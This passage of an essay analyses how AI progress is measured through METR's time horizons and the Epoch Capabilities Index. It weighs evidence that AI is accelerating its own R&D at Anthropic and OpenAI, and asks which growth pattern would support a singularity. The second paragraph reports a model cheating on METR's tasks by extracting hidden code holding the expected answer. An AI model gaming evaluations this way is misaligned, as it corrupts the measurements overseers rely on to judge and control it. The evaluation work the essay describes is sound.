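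Since May 2026 the chart has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because the revised set has few tasks that long. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the others. Estimates below 16 hours can also be very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The systems reached the limit of the test sooner than some METR staff had expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and that forecasts made just a month earlier already felt much too cautious.

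Stronger systems also cheat on the tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts, so METR could not simply add the result to the curve.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated evaluation in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The results were worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered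 none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling on tasks with checkable answers while models improve slowly at choosing what to research next. A system that designs its own successor needs to be able to do both kinds of work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of tests. Its underlying model assumes that a system's score on a test depends on the difference between the system's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

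score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a describes how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Because the tests overlap, it can compare systems that never took the same test, and it can add harder tests when the best systems score near the maximum on the old ones.

Only the difference between C and D affects the score, so the zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

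That looks like linear growth, while METR's series looks exponential. The reason is in the equations. METR's curve can be rewritten as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln H − ln t)))

which has the same form as the index. The logarithm of the horizon, ln H, takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of the task's length takes the place of difficulty. METR publishes H, while Epoch AI publishes something closer to ln H. The two series are related as strength and rating are in chess, and a straight line in one is what a steady exponential in the other would produce. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, 14 points a year work out at about five points per doubling. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions extrapolations that use index scores to extend METR's chart.

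The measures differ in how they determine difficulty. METR uses human working time, which has a unit that everybody understands. The index derives difficulty from the AI systems' own scores, so a test counts as difficult if systems with a high C fail it.

If a point at 160 stands for a smaller improvement than a point at 140, the index can rise faster while AI improves at the same pace as before, so a faster rise doesn't prove that progress is speeding up. Nobody can check by comparing how long the same stretch of the index takes at two different times, because the best systems pass each level only once. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans has the same problem if, as *AI 2027* says, later doublings of task length are easier than early ones.

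### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In the feedback models, growth accelerates because AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its family of models, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go at most a third faster.

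METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides outside evidence on the speed of progress. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examined results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

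The estimate varies a good deal with the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range and explains how METR's result differs from an earlier one by Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the alternative analyses.

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 to 3 |
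| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the same tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is not real. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than those of other companies. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

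A faster pace is evidence for the feedback models only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, which means AI makes progress about two-thirds faster.

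Anthropic's employees think the effect on their own work is far larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, they put their productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the sample size and wording of an Anthropic staff survey and noted that people judge such effects badly. The two figures can still be reconciled. If AI made a little under half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about two-thirds faster.

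Counts of code have a similar weakness. Kwa, writing for himself and not for METR, argues that if the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck and used to take half the time, instant coding could at most double the output of code. A larger increase would suggest that people now write more code for each good idea, for example by testing many more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

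The biggest weakness of METR's study is that outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. The study is better evidence than a company's description of itself, but it is a single study of one company by one organization, and METR and Anthropic's researchers are both unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

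It is more certain that AI progress has accelerated than what form the acceleration takes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They do make a single jump less likely, but the newest models would also score higher if the pace of progress had doubled once and then stayed constant. That would lead to a very different future from a pace that keeps doubling.

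### What OpenAI's research tasks show

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. The figures are self-reported, but they cover real work rather than tests. Agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

METR's curve can be fitted to these numbers, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups.

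| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which agents succeed half the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. The 80 percent estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from two data points to much shorter tasks. Still, both results can be true, because agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

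Naam finds that, at the 80 percent level, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart or the original *AI 2027* scenario would predict, and that the gap is widening. He argues that tests favour clear-cut problems because a computer has to mark the answers, and that work inside companies is much messier. He uses hardly any Anthropic data because he thinks the company has not released figures of the same quality.

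His complaint about the level of ability is less damaging than his complaint about its growth. A horizon of 2.2 hours is about a seventh of the 16 hours at which METR's tasks run out. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, the horizon on real work would trail the test horizon by about a year, and forecasters could correct for that. A longer doubling time on real work would be a bigger problem, as it was for Kurzweil's forecast. But four months of data from one company are limited evidence, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they ask of agents as the agents improved. If people give agents harder work as soon as they succeed at easy work, the success rate will rise more slowly than ability.

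The results also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, but at only 29 percent of requests to build environments for training or testing models. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team for three months rather than lose access to the agents. Taken literally, this means the agents multiply a team's labour by about 1.7. That matches the effect inferred from METR's study, although both numbers depend partly on guesses. The same respondents said the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models had come mostly from humans.

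### Which pattern would support which growth law?

If growth is proportional to what already exists, the horizon should keep the same doubling time and the index should rise by the same number of points each year. METR's data up to early 2025 fit this pattern. But they don't establish the cause assumed in dW/dt = kW, because companies were also adding staff and computing power, which can keep growth exponential too.

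If growth were accelerating, the doubling time would shrink repeatedly. This shrinking would support the feedback models if progress also sped up most where AI does most of the research, without faster growth in staff or chips. METR's study at Anthropic is the first serious attempt to look for this pattern. A single acceleration over a year is consistent with either a feedback loop or a one-time gain from better tools.

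Growth can also appear to accelerate without any feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year, the other grows tenfold, and the faster one starts with 18 percent of the revenue, the total grows 4.7-fold in the first year, 6-fold in the second and nearly 8-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes. A measure of AI ability that averages over fast-improving and slow-improving skills can appear to accelerate for the same reason.

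If capabilities were saturating, the doubling time would lengthen and the yearly gain on the index would shrink. The slowdown would have to appear on several kinds of task, and on tests that the best systems still mostly fail, because percentage scores always flatten out near 100. The poor results on judgement are the closest thing to a warning sign so far, but they show that ability is low, and nobody has tracked them long enough to say whether it is levelling off.

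Even a clear pattern would leave the question of a singularity open, as Ord argued, because data cover only the levels reached so far. Measurements of intelligence are also too rough to distinguish between growth laws close to exponential, as METR's series illustrates. Between GPT-4 and the 16-hour limit, the horizon doubled about eight times. If growth is exponential, all eight doublings take equally long. In the power equation with r at 1.1, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before, so the eighth takes about three-fifths as long as the first. The horizon would then become infinite after roughly 15 times the present doubling time, or a little over five years if the present doubling time is 131 days. METR's 95 percent interval for the average doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so the data can hardly show how much the individual doublings have shortened.

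The horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of research, so even an infinite horizon need not make the next AI system arrive sooner. Ord therefore suggests also tracking whether the measured exponent is changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. METR looked for obstacles to faster progress at Anthropic and saw no significant ones for the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.
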